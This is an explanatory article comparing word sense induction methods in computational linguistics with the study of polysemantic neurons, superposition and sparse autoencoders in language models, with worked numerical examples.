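# What Word Sense Induction Reveals about Polysemantic Neurons and Superposition

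## What do an ambiguous word and a polysemantic neuron have in common?

Word sense induction is the task in computational linguistics of finding a word's meanings from raw text, without a dictionary or labelled examples. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks work internally, face a similar task when one unit of a language model fires on several unrelated kinds of text and they try to separate the kinds. In both tasks, researchers have to group the many contexts in which a single item appears, without being given a list of the groups.

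### Words and their senses

A word sense is one of the meanings that a word form can have. Linguists call it homonymy when a form has unrelated meanings, as with *bank*, which can mean the side of a river or a business that lends money. In polysemy the meanings are related, as with the *mouth* of an animal and the *mouth* of a river, where most speakers can see how one use grew out of the other. The border between the two is blurred, because meanings can be more or less related and present speakers' sense of whether they are related may not match the word's history.

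Word sense disambiguation starts from a fixed list of senses, usually a dictionary's. Given the sentence "She sat on the bank and watched the boats", a program has to choose the right sense of *bank* from the list. In word sense induction, the program has no list. It receives only sentences that contain *bank*, say a thousand of them, and sorts them into groups, one for each meaning it finds. The program determines how many groups there are but doesn't name them.

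Word sense disambiguation and word sense induction are scored very differently. A disambiguation program picks a dictionary entry, which is either correct or not. An induction program groups sentences by the word's meaning, and researchers compare its groups with a gold standard, the sense labels that human annotators gave the same sentences. If the program returns three groups where the annotators saw two senses, it may have made a mistake or found a real distinction that the annotators' dictionary leaves out. How finely to divide meanings is called the problem of granularity.

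### The parts of a language model

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, or equivalently an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. For two arrows of length one, it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from this vector, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream, and adds the result back in. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's. Feed-forward layers, also called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, sit between the attention layers and work on each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the residual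 vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the residual stream. The units between the two matrices are the neurons, and a neuron's activation is the number it takes on a given input. One common nonlinear function, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still commonly study, has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 MLP layers. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 has about 2.3 million in total.

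The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons in this sense. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using a thought experiment on word vectors. If we apply an invertible linear map to all the vectors and undo it in the weights that follow, the model behaves exactly as before, although every coordinate now holds something different. An MLP layer, however, applies its nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. This distinguishes those coordinates from other directions and gives some reason to hope that a single neuron might stand for a single thing.

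### Polysemantic neurons

A neuron in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single thing is monosemantic. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to a server) and Korean text. Image models have polysemantic neurons too. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites one in the image classifier ResNet50 that is highly active on pictures of lipstick and of wild boars.

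The name "polysemantic neuron" can be confusing because, in linguistic terms, such a neuron resembles a homonym more than a polysemous word. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), the idea entered machine learning in 2016 with work on "multifaceted" neurons, which fire for many different types of feature, and the narrower term "polysemantic" applies when those features are unrelated. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) use "polysemous" only for words and "polysemantic" only for a model's activations.

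### Superposition, and why it is something else

Superposition is one proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons. It assumes that a model represents features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French", as directions in its activations. A layer with m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks represent more features than that by using directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, in which an active feature makes its neighbours look a little active as well. If most features are absent from most inputs, the interference is rare enough to tolerate.

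The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of superposition with two conditions. Every feature in the set must have a nonzero inner product with at least one other, and a single decoder (a rule for reading feature values back from the activations) must recover all of them to a stated accuracy. Neither condition involves individual neurons, so polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, in several known ways.

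The simplest case is a rotation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with each feature lying along its own neuron's axis. If we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, and reversing the rotation restores the original arrangement. The nonlinear function in an MLP layer pushes features towards the neuron axes, but not strongly enough to prevent every such case.

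Training can also produce polysemantic neurons by accident. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks wide enough to give every feature its own neuron. Random starting weights sometimes placed several features near the same neuron, and noise or a training pressure towards sparse activity then kept them there. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add that noise during training can force a network to spread features redundantly over its neurons.

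Bricken and colleagues also argue that the loss used to train language models can favor polysemantic neurons even without superposition. Suppose a single neuron is either on or off, and exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, is present at a time. Each feature determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. No decoder could distinguish A from B using this polysemantic neuron's output, so the recovery condition fails and this is not superposition.

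According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in real language models comes from each of these causes. Superposition is a hypothesis to explain the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe.

### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest clear picture of superposition has three features in a plane. Give each a vector of length one, at 120 degrees to the other two:

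w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Every pair has an inner product of −0.5. If the features have strengths f₁, f₂ and f₃, none of them negative, the layer holds the vector

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃

The first coordinate of h is f₁ − (f₂ + f₃)/2 and the second is (√3/2)(f₂ − f₃), so both are polysemantic. We read a feature back by taking the inner product of h with its vector and applying a ReLU.

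When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero and returns (1, 0, 0), which exactly matches the input. The same holds at any strength.

With two features active at strength 1, the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the readout is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which identifies the right features but halves their strengths. When the strengths are unequal, the readout can miss the weaker feature entirely. For example, true values of (1, 0.4, 0) give a readout of (0.8, 0, 0). With all three features equally active, the vectors cancel and h is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one.

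When two features are active, h still holds the information, but the readout fails to recover it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three vectors for red, green and blue, and points out that if at most two colours are present, h determines both amounts. Subtracting the smallest of the three inner products from each of them and multiplying by ⅔ recovers both amounts, which gives (1, 0.4, 0) for the example above. But this rule needs a comparison across features, which a linear map followed by a ReLU cannot make.

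Whether the simple readout is good enough depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each is present at strength 1 with probability p, independently of the others. The share of a feature's variance that the ReLU readout recovers then works out as

R² = 1 − p(1 + p) / (2(1 − p))

This is 0.995 when p is 1%, 0.94 when p is 10%, and only 0.25 when p is 50%. The best linear readout recovers two thirds regardless of p. So the arrangement works well when features are rare and the readout is nonlinear, but poorly when features are common.

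In larger arrangements some overlaps are positive, so the readout also needs a negative bias, a constant subtracted before the ReLU to remove small false signals. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with 50 on-or-off features in 25 dimensions. The directions of any two features have an inner product of 1/7 or −1/7. By their theorem, a readout with a suitable bias correctly identifies the active features whenever at most three are on. It can also succeed with more, such as the six in their illustration, but that depends on which features are on.

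Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that training alone can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress artificial features through a narrow layer and reconstruct them with a ReLU readout. Given five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were usually present stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. The experimenters chose the features, and they said it was "very unclear" what would generalise to real networks.

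### Sparse autoencoders

In a real model, nobody knows the features in advance, so researchers have to estimate them from the activations. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that reconstructs a larger network's activations from a few active units out of many. This is a form of sparse coding, which represents each vector as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers had earlier used sparse coding to extract word senses from word vectors, as Shi and colleagues note.

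An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here the two W's are matrices, the two b's are bias vectors and σ is a nonlinear function. The entries of z are the latents. Each latent has a column of W_dec as its direction, so the decoder writes x as a weighted sum of directions. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

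‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

on a large sample of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sum of the latents' values times a constant λ, and it pushes most of them to zero. During training the columns of W_dec have to keep a limited length, or the network could evade the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging W_dec to match.

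Sparsity itself is usually reported as L0, the average number of latents that are not zero on an input. At a fixed dictionary size, lower L0 generally costs more reconstruction error. The main choices for σ are these:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest.
- TopK keeps the k largest values on each input and sets the others to zero, which fixes L0 directly.
- JumpReLU keeps a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and otherwise sets it to zero.

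Part of the reason for moving beyond the ReLU is that the λ penalty makes active latents too weak, in addition to making most latents inactive. For example, the loss for a single latent whose correct value is 1 is lowest when the latent is 1 − λ/2.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Their main dictionary had 4,096 latents, and their largest had 131,072. They chose SAEs over stronger sparse-coding methods partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access. The SAE's encoder is therefore about as powerful as the ReLU readout in the three-feature example, and it can make similar errors when features occur together.

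A latent is an estimate, and calling it a feature of the model is a further claim. The researcher chooses the number of latents, and a larger dictionary may break one latent into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting.

### Two comparisons between words and neurons

One can compare a neuron to a word, and its firings, the places in a body of text where its activation is high, to the word's occurrences. The researcher's job is to sort the firings into groups. For the neuron that Bricken and colleagues describe, a good sorting would separate the citations from the Korean. Each group is a mode, whose firings share a meaning or a role in the computation, and modes correspond to word senses. As in word sense induction, the researcher has no list of the modes and does not know how many there are. The comparison assumes that neurons are worth sorting, which is disputed in 2026.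 Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

The analogy is imperfect because an occurrence of *bank* normally has one sense, while a neuron's activation can be the sum of contributions from two features present at once, as in the three-feature example. Such an activation can't be assigned to just one feature.

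The other comparison uses real words as test cases. Dictionaries and annotators have recorded which occurrences of *space* mean the region beyond the atmosphere and which mean a gap, so a researcher can check whether a model's neurons or an SAE's latents respond differently to the two meanings. Minegishi and colleagues built a test from 1,112 pairs of contexts that share a word, half with the same meaning and half with different ones. They check whether the most active latent on the word differs between the two contexts when, and only when, the meaning does. The test's labels stipulate how finely meanings are divided. For example, an open space in the jungle and the space between a man's teeth count as one meaning.

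An ambiguous word can make a neuron look polysemantic when it isn't. A neuron that fires for both senses of *bank* seems to respond to two unrelated things, rivers and loans. But Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) point out in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that it may simply be detecting the word form. In that case the neuron responds to one thing, and only the word is ambiguous.

The most obvious difference between words and neurons is that a researcher can switch a neuron off, by replacing its activation with zero or its average, and run the model again to measure the change. A linguist cannot do the same with the river sense of *bank*. Shi and colleagues report that Gurnee and colleagues (2023) switched off neurons that detect French text. Switching off one of these neurons raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. So a neuron whose meaning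 is obvious to a reader can have very little effect on the model's predictions.

Ait Hou and Hwa applied the method to the senses of 53 ambiguous words in GPT-2. For each word, they found neurons that responded much more to one sense than to another, and switched them off by replacing their activations with average values. They then measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions of a text get worse. Switching off the neurons for sense A raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences that used sense A and lowered it by 0.10 on those that used sense B. Switching off the neurons for sense B raised it by 2.62 on sense B and by 0.10 on sense A. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered perplexity by 0.64 on sense A and by 0.32 on sense B. The 0.55 rise on sense A is therefore no larger than the change caused by switching off random neurons, but the 2.62 rise on sense B is much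 harder to attribute to chance.

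## How can a program find a word's senses without a dictionary?

Word sense induction methods rely on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Pantel and Lin (2002), in *Discovering Word Senses from Text*, illustrate it with an invented word. A reader who learns that *tezgüno* is made from corn, comes in bottles and makes you drunk will guess that it is an alcoholic drink. Word sense induction applies the same idea to the occurrences of one word. If two occurrences of *bank* have similar contexts, they probably have the same sense.

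### Clustering context vectors

Schütze's *Automatic Word Sense Discrimination* (1998) describes a method that many later ones build on. The program first gives every common word a vector recording how often it occurs near each of 2,000 frequent words in a large body of newspaper text. For each occurrence of the ambiguous word, it then adds up the vectors of the surrounding words, giving less weight to words like *idea* that turn up in documents on any subject. The sum is the occurrence's context vector.

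The program then groups the context vectors by k-means clustering. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps. Each final centre represents a sense, and the program gives a new occurrence of the word the sense whose centre is closest to its context vector.

In the best version, the program also merges dimensions that tend to vary together, compressing the word vectors to 100 dimensions before clustering. In Schütze's small example, *gangster* and *criminal* share few neighbours because they belong to different styles of writing. Compression raises the similarity of their vectors from 0.17 to 0.61.

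### A worked example

Suppose we count how often some context words occur near *loan*, *street* and *water*, and list the counts in that order. The counts below are invented. We use two context words from each sentence and don't weight or compress the counts.

| | Sentence | Word vectors | Context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bank cut the interest on her mortgage. | interest (3, 0, 0), mortgage (4, 0, 0) | (7, 0, 0) |
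| 2 | The firm repaid its debt to the bank. | firm (2, 1, 0), debt (4, 0, 0) | (6, 1, 0) |
| 3 | A cashier locked the door of the bank. | cashier (3, 1, 0), door (0, 3, 0) | (3, 4, 0) |
| 4 | A queue of customers stood outside the bank. | queue (1, 3, 0), customers (3, 1, 0) | (4, 4, 0) |
| 5 | The boat drifted into the reeds by the bank. | boat (0, 0, 4), reeds (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 7) |
| 6 | An angler slipped in the mud on the bank. | angler (0, 0, 3), mud (0, 1, 3) | (0, 1, 6) |
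| 7 | The pilot put the plane into a steep bank. | pilot (0, 0, 1), plane (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |

Sentences 5 and 6 share no context words, but their vectors are almost the same, because *boat*, *reeds*, *angler* and *mud* all occur near *water*. Adding up word vectors therefore shows a similarity that comparing the words themselves would miss.

We look for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between the vectors and the centres of their groups. For the first six sentences and two groups, the best grouping is {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}. The centres are (5, 2.25, 0) and (0, 0.5, 6.5), and the total is 23.75. It separates the two homonyms, the lender and the riverside.

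With three groups, the best choice is {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, and the total falls to 2.5. The program has now separated the bank as a company from the bank as a building, which is a case of polysemy. We can't use the total to decide whether two groups or three is right, because it keeps falling as we add groups and reaches zero when every sentence has its own group.

Sentence 7 uses a rare sense, the tilting of an aircraft. The best grouping puts it with the riverside sentences when there are two groups, with the bank-building sentences when there are three, and in a group of its own only when there are four.

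Schütze fixed the number of clusters in advance, at two or ten, and considered it an advantage that users can adjust the granularity. Two clusters of *space* separate outer space from room or extent, while a larger number can also separate office space from exhibition space. He excluded senses that made up less than 15% of a word's occurrences from the scoring, so his results don't show how well the method finds those rarer senses. The method captures little besides topic. It has trouble with *train* in the sense of "teach", since people can train for almost anything, and it doesn't use the helpful difference between *interest in* and *interest on*.

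### Removing what a known sense explains

A word's frequent sense can hide a rare one. In the newspaper text that Pantel and Lin used, *plant* usually means a factory. Of the 30 words most similar to it, only *tree* relates to living plants.

Clustering by committee groups words instead of occurrences. Each noun has a vector of grammatical contexts, such as being the object of *sip*, weighted by how strongly the noun is associated with each context. The program finds small groups of very similar nouns, called committees, and keeps a new committee only if it differs enough from those already found. It then repeats the search among the nouns that no committee covers.

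The program then assigns each noun to its most similar committee and deletes the features they share from the noun. For example, after assigning *plant* to a committee of factories, the program removes the word's factory contexts. The remaining contexts are much more similar to a committee of shrubs and perennials, so the program assigns *plant* to that one too. The process stops when no remaining committee reaches a similarity threshold (0.18 in the main experiment). The program found more than one sense for 2,869 of the 13,403 nouns.

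The number of senses therefore depends on thresholds. The method is more likely than k-means to find a rare sense, but only if other nouns with a similar meaning form a committee. It produces a list of the word's senses, and assigning individual occurrences to them takes a further step.

*A Quantitative Evaluation of Global Word Sense Induction* (Apidianaki and Van de Cruys, 2011) uses a related method. The program first finds 50 broad dimensions of meaning shared by all nouns. It then assigns a noun to its closest cluster, weakens the features that belong to that cluster's main dimensions, and checks whether the noun now fits another cluster. For *chip*, it finds clusters about computers, food and manufactured goods.

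The more cautious of two stopping rules accepts a new sense only if the altered vector is closer to a different cluster. It gave an average of 1.58 senses per noun on the test data. The other rule also accepts the next-best clusters down to a similarity of 0.2, and it gave an average of 5.42.

### Cutting up a network of neighbours

Véronis (2003), in *HyperLex*, represented a word's contexts as a network. Agirre, Martínez and colleagues (2006) explain the procedure in *Evaluating and optimizing the parameters of an unsupervised graph-based WSD algorithm*. The program collects the paragraphs that contain the target word and links any two other nouns that occur in the same paragraph. The length of the link between nouns i and j is

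1 − max[P(i | j), P(j | i)]

where P(i | j) is the share of the paragraphs containing j that also contain i. For example, if *reeds* occurs in 20 paragraphs and 15 of them contain *water*, which is more common, the length is 0.25. By default, the program drops links longer than 0.9.

The most frequent noun becomes the first hub if it has enough links and they are short enough. Its neighbours can no longer become hubs. The program then repeats this with the most frequent noun left, until the remaining candidates are too rare. It attaches every other noun to exactly one hub, using the set of links that connects the whole network with the smallest total length. To classify an occurrence, the program gives each surrounding noun's hub a score, which is higher the closer the noun is to that hub in the network, and picks the hub with the highest total.

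Ruling out a hub's neighbours makes rare senses easier to find, much as deleting features does in clustering by committee. Véronis reports that the method can isolate uses that make up about 1% of a word's occurrences.

Seven parameters indirectly control the number of hubs. Agirre and colleagues tuned them on hand-labelled sentences. The default settings gave an average of 9.2 hubs per noun, and the best of about 6,700 combinations gave 77.7. Human annotators used only 5.1 senses per noun in the test data. Precision on that data rose from 59.9% to 64.6%. Their scoring converts hubs into dictionary senses, so splitting one sense among many hubs carries little penalty.

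### Pseudowords

To test an induction program, researchers normally need people to label many sentences by hand. They can avoid this work by using pseudowords. A researcher takes two unrelated words, such as *banana* and *door*, replaces every occurrence of either with *banana/door*, and runs the program on the result. The original text shows which occurrences should be grouped together.

Pseudowords are easier to disambiguate than real ambiguous words. With two clusters and the best word vectors, Schütze's program correctly classified 98.6% of the occurrences of ten pseudowords, but only 80.8% of the occurrences of ten natural words. He built the pseudowords from pairs of phrases, such as *heart disease* and *reserve board*, that mostly come from clearly different topics. They therefore imitate homonymy, and success with them is little evidence that a program can separate related meanings.

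Pseudowords do, however, let researchers control how rare a sense is. In *Using Pseudowords for Algorithm Comparison*, Cecchini, Riedl and Biemann (2017) combined 50 nouns from five frequency bands into 1,225 pseudowords and tested four network methods that don't fix the number of clusters in advance. One of these, Chinese Whispers, starts with every word in its own class. Each word then repeatedly adopts the class most strongly represented among its neighbours, so densely linked regions come to share a class.

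Cecchini and colleagues kept only the 500 strongest neighbours of each pseudoword. In 84 of 100 pseudowords that combined a noun from the rarest band with one from the most common, one of the two nouns had no neighbours of its own in the co-occurrence network, so no clustering algorithm could have recovered the second sense. No pseudoword made from two nouns in the same band lost a sense this way.

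The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues serve a similar purpose in interpretability. Because the experimenters choose the features, they know what a method should recover.

### Senses as hidden causes

Bayesian methods assume that a word's sense helps to produce the words around it, and work backwards from those words to the sense. In the model of Brody and Lapata (2009), in *Bayesian Word Sense Induction*, each occurrence of the target has its own mixture of senses. To produce a context word, the model draws a sense from the mixture and then draws a word from that sense's vocabulary. The probability of a context word w is

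P(w) = Σⱼ P(w | sense j) P(sense j)

The program starts by giving every context word a random sense label, and then revises the labels one at a time. In the version with a single type of context feature, it chooses label j for the word w with a probability proportional to

(n(w, j) + β) / (n(j) + Vβ) × (c(j) + α)

Here n(w, j) is the number of other times w has label j, n(j) is the total number of other context words with label j, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The count c(j) is the number of other words in the same context with label j. The constants α and β keep the probabilities above zero. A word therefore tends to take a label that it often has elsewhere and that is common among its neighbours.

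Brody and Lapata set α to 0.02. If nine neighbours have label 1 and none has label 2, the last factor is 9.02 for label 1 and 0.02 for label 2, a ratio of 451. So the model allows a mixture of senses in each context but strongly favours one. The program finally gives each occurrence its most probable sense.

They used the same number of senses for every word, because tuning it separately for each would have taken too long. Of the values from three to nine, four worked best after training on the *Wall Street Journal* and eight after training on the British National Corpus, which covers many kinds of writing. With eight senses for *drug*, the program divided illegal drugs among four overlapping groups, so the extra senses don't necessarily capture rare meanings.

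Yao and Van Durme (2011), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Word Sense Induction*, use a hierarchical Dirichlet process, a model that infers the number of senses. Roughly, the model assigns each context word either to an existing sense, with a probability that grows with the sense's size, or to a new one. A rare sense can get its own group if its vocabulary is distinctive enough to outweigh the preference for large groups.

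The program inferred an average of 5.8 senses per word from the *Wall Street Journal* and 9.4 from the British National Corpus. On test sentences from the *Journal*, it used an average of 3.9 of the senses it had inferred from the *Journal* and 4.6 of those from the British National Corpus, while the annotators used 3.9. But the number of senses still depends on parameters that control how readily the program adds new ones, and Yao and Van Durme tuned these on labelled data.

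### Clustering the substitutes

A language model can also describe a word's context by listing other words that would fit there. *Lender* could replace *bank* in the sentence about the mortgage, and *shore* could replace it in the sentence about the reeds. Substitutes reflect grammar and word order as well as topic, so they can help with words like *interest*, whose sense is hard to tell from the topic alone.

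Amrami and Goldberg (2018), in *Word Sense Induction with Neural biLM and Symmetric Patterns*, used two language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, to estimate the probability of each possible substitute for a word. For each occurrence of the word, the program draws several small samples of substitutes, then clusters the samples from all the occurrences together. If 15 of an occurrence's 20 samples fall into one cluster and five into another, the program assigns the occurrence to those clusters with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

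This version used a fixed number of clusters. In *Towards better substitution-based word sense induction* (2019), Amrami and Goldberg switched to the language model BERT and let the number vary from word to word. Their program distinguishes strong senses from weak ones, so what happens to a rare sense depends on the cutoff between them. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch had to adapt this step for a dataset in which some words occur only twice (*In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, 2025).

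*A Comparative Study of Lexical Substitution Approaches based on Neural Language Models* (2020) uses a simpler version that keeps the 200 most probable substitutes for each occurrence and gives less weight to those that appear for many occurrences. Eyal, Sadde and colleagues made the approach efficient enough to label the English Wikipedia with induced senses in *Large Scale Substitution-based Word Sense Induction* (2022).

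### Using language models more directly

A program can also cluster the vectors that a language model computes for the target word in each sentence. This is close to Schütze's method, except that the vectors come from the model's layers instead of from adding up word vectors. The user can fix the number of clusters or use a rule that estimates it for each word. A model called PolyLM instead learns sense vectors during training. It gives each word a fixed number of them and treats the word's probability in a context as the sum of its senses' probabilities.

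Large language models can also define or group a word's occurrences. Mosolova and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Periti and colleagues in which a model writes a definition for each occurrence, and a program then clusters vectors of the definitions. Mosolova and colleagues instead gave a model a set of sentences containing the same word and asked it to group them by the word's meaning. Their method needs one request per word instead of one per occurrence.

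They tested GPT-4o and two Llama models, all from 2024 and far behind the best models of late 2026. After about 300 examples, the Llama models tended to stop, repeat one answer or produce irrelevant sentences. Splitting the examples into batches would mean merging the senses found in each. It would also make rare senses harder to find, since a sense with 1% of occurrences would appear only about three times in a batch of 300. On a test with a natural mix of ambiguous and unambiguous words, none of the models scored better than a rule that gives every word one sense.

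Mosolova and colleagues got better results when they used Wiktionary, an online dictionary, to supply extra example sentences, pairs of sentences that must share a cluster, or the number of clusters. These versions give up part of the original aim of doing without a dictionary.

### One sense or several active units

k-means and sparse coding both approximate a vector x using a list of stored vectors, which we can write as the columns of a matrix D:

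x ≈ Dz

In k-means, the columns are the cluster centres. Hard clustering gives each occurrence exactly one sense because z contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. In sparse coding, z can have several nonzero entries of different sizes. A TopK sparse autoencoder with k = 1 would be close to a clustering program, although its one active latent could still vary in strength.

In the sentence "The bank held the mortgage on the boat," the vectors for *mortgage* and *boat* add up to (4, 0, 4). This sum has a squared distance of 22.5 from both the lender centre, (6.5, 0.5, 0), and the riverside centre, (0, 0.5, 6.5), so k-means would have to choose between them arbitrarily. Sparse coding can combine the centres by multiplying each by about 0.61 and adding the results, which gives (3.95, 0.61, 3.95) and reduces the squared error to 0.37.

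The sparse code describes the context much better, but it is misleading about the word, because *bank* means only a lender here and the boat is what the loan paid for. For coarse senses, it is usually reasonable to assume that each occurrence has only one sense. When Schütze labelled his test sentences, he found fewer than five in which the sense wasn't obvious. He also noted that with finer distinctions, many occurrences fit several senses.

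Soft clustering still assumes that each occurrence of a word has one sense. Its probabilities add up to 1, so if the lender sense of "bank" becomes more likely, the riverside sense becomes less likely. In a sparse code, two units can be fully active at once, as when two features are present in the same activation vector of a language model.

The vector for a whole word is also a sum. In Schütze's system, the vector for *suit* combines its occurrences in reports of court cases with those in articles about clothes, so it lies somewhere between the two topics. Schütze separated the senses by going back to the individual occurrences. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues later used sparse coding to extract senses from the word vectors themselves.

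## Did word vectors already show superposition?

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of a few hundred numbers that a program computes for a word from the words around it in a large body of text. Each word form gets only one vector, so *tie* has the same vector whether it means a garment, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. Many researchers saw this as a defect. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the vector still contains the senses, added together, and that sparse coding can separate them. They presented this as a new method of word sense induction.

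Their claim is that

v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃) + …

Here v(tie₁) is the vector the garment sense would have if someone had labelled every *tie* in the text by its meaning and the program had treated each sense as a separate word. None of the weights α is negative.

### Why the senses add up

Arora and colleagues first tested the idea on pseudowords. They merged two random words into one and computed a vector for the merged word, leaving all other vectors unchanged. The new vector was almost a weighted sum of the two original words' vectors. The cosine of the angle between the new vector and the plane containing those two vectors averaged 0.97, where 1 would mean that it lay exactly in the plane. For a random vector in 300 dimensions, this cosine would be about 0.08.

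To explain the result, they used a model of how text arises. The model represents the topic at each point in a text by a vector c, which drifts slowly as the text goes on. The probability of a word w is

P(w | c) = exp(c · v_w) / Z_c

where Z_c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Words whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as c are therefore the most likely. The version that Arora, Li and colleagues published in 2018 uses a simpler variant, in which a single c produces all n words in a short window of text. The model draws c from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ.

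Suppose we see only the word w and want to estimate the topic. If Z_c is roughly proportional to exp(‖c‖²), the average topic given w is

(Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹ v_w

where I is the identity matrix. If we see the whole window, the average topic is

(Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ (v₁ + … + v_n)

The average of the second estimate over all windows containing w must equal the first. Therefore

v_w ≈ T u_w

where u_w is the average of the word vectors in those windows, and T = n(Σ⁻¹ + 2I)(Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ is the same matrix for every word. Apart from Schütze's weighting, u_w is an average of the context vectors that he clustered.

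Now merge two words that occur f₁ and f₂ times. A share f₁/(f₁ + f₂) of the merged word's windows comes from the first word and the rest from the second, so its u is the average of theirs, weighted by these shares. Multiplying by T preserves the weights, which gives

v ≈ [f₁/(f₁ + f₂)] v₁ + [f₂/(f₁ + f₂)] v₂

The same argument applies to a real word if we treat its senses as separate words that share a spelling. Each sense's weight is then its share of the word's occurrences.

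### What happens to a rare sense

Suppose a word has two senses, represented by perpendicular unit vectors s₁ and s₂. If the first sense makes up 80% of the word's occurrences and the second 20%, the word's vector is 0.8s₁ + 0.2s₂, which has a length of about 0.82. Its cosine similarity is 0.97 with the common sense but only 0.24 with the rare one. A list of the word's nearest neighbours would therefore include very few words related to the rare sense, as with Pantel and Lin's *plant*.

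The 2016 preprint gives rare senses more weight. It assumes that word vectors fit the logarithm of a ratio: how often two words occur together, divided by how often they would by chance. Suppose we merge a rare word with one that is r times as common. The rare word's co-occurrence counts stay the same, but the merged word is 1 + r times as frequent as the rare word, so the logarithm for each of those co-occurrences falls by log(1 + r). The rare sense's weight therefore shrinks with the logarithm of r. In the pseudoword experiment, the common word's weight stayed near 1 and the rare word's was about 1 − 0.5 log₁₀ r.

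For two senses at right angles, the cosine between the word's vector and the rarer sense is then:

| Rarer sense's share of occurrences | Weights equal to shares (2018) | Logarithmic weights (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.34 |

For the published version, Arora and colleagues trained new vectors for pseudowords and compared them with the weighted averages that their theorem predicts. The average cosine ranged from 0.72 to 0.91, depending on the type of word vector and the number of pairs they merged. This supports the claim that senses add up but provides little evidence about the weights. In the 80/20 example, the vectors that the two versions predict have a cosine of 0.93, so a match of 0.91 with one doesn't rule out the other.

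They also tested real ambiguous words, using sense vectors they built from WordNet, a large lexical database. The cosine between a word's vector and the closest combination of its sense vectors averaged 0.72 to 0.76. This is far above chance, but the combination could use any weights, and a good part of each vector remains unexplained.

### Why one word is not enough

Even if the claim were exactly true, we couldn't find the senses of *tie* from its vector alone. For any vector x,

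v(tie) = ½x + ½(2v(tie) − x)

so any x could pass for one of two senses. We need some other reason to prefer one decomposition.

Arora and colleagues get this from the rest of the vocabulary. The garment sense of *tie* occurs in the same kind of text as *trousers* and *blouse*, so a single direction for text about clothes should help to reconstruct all three vectors. They call such directions atoms of discourse. Their program looks for unit vectors A₁, …, A_m and weights that minimise

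Σ_w ‖v_w − Σ_j α_{w,j}A_j‖²

with at most k nonzero weights for each word. It uses a standard algorithm called k-SVD, which alternates between improving the weights and improving the atoms.

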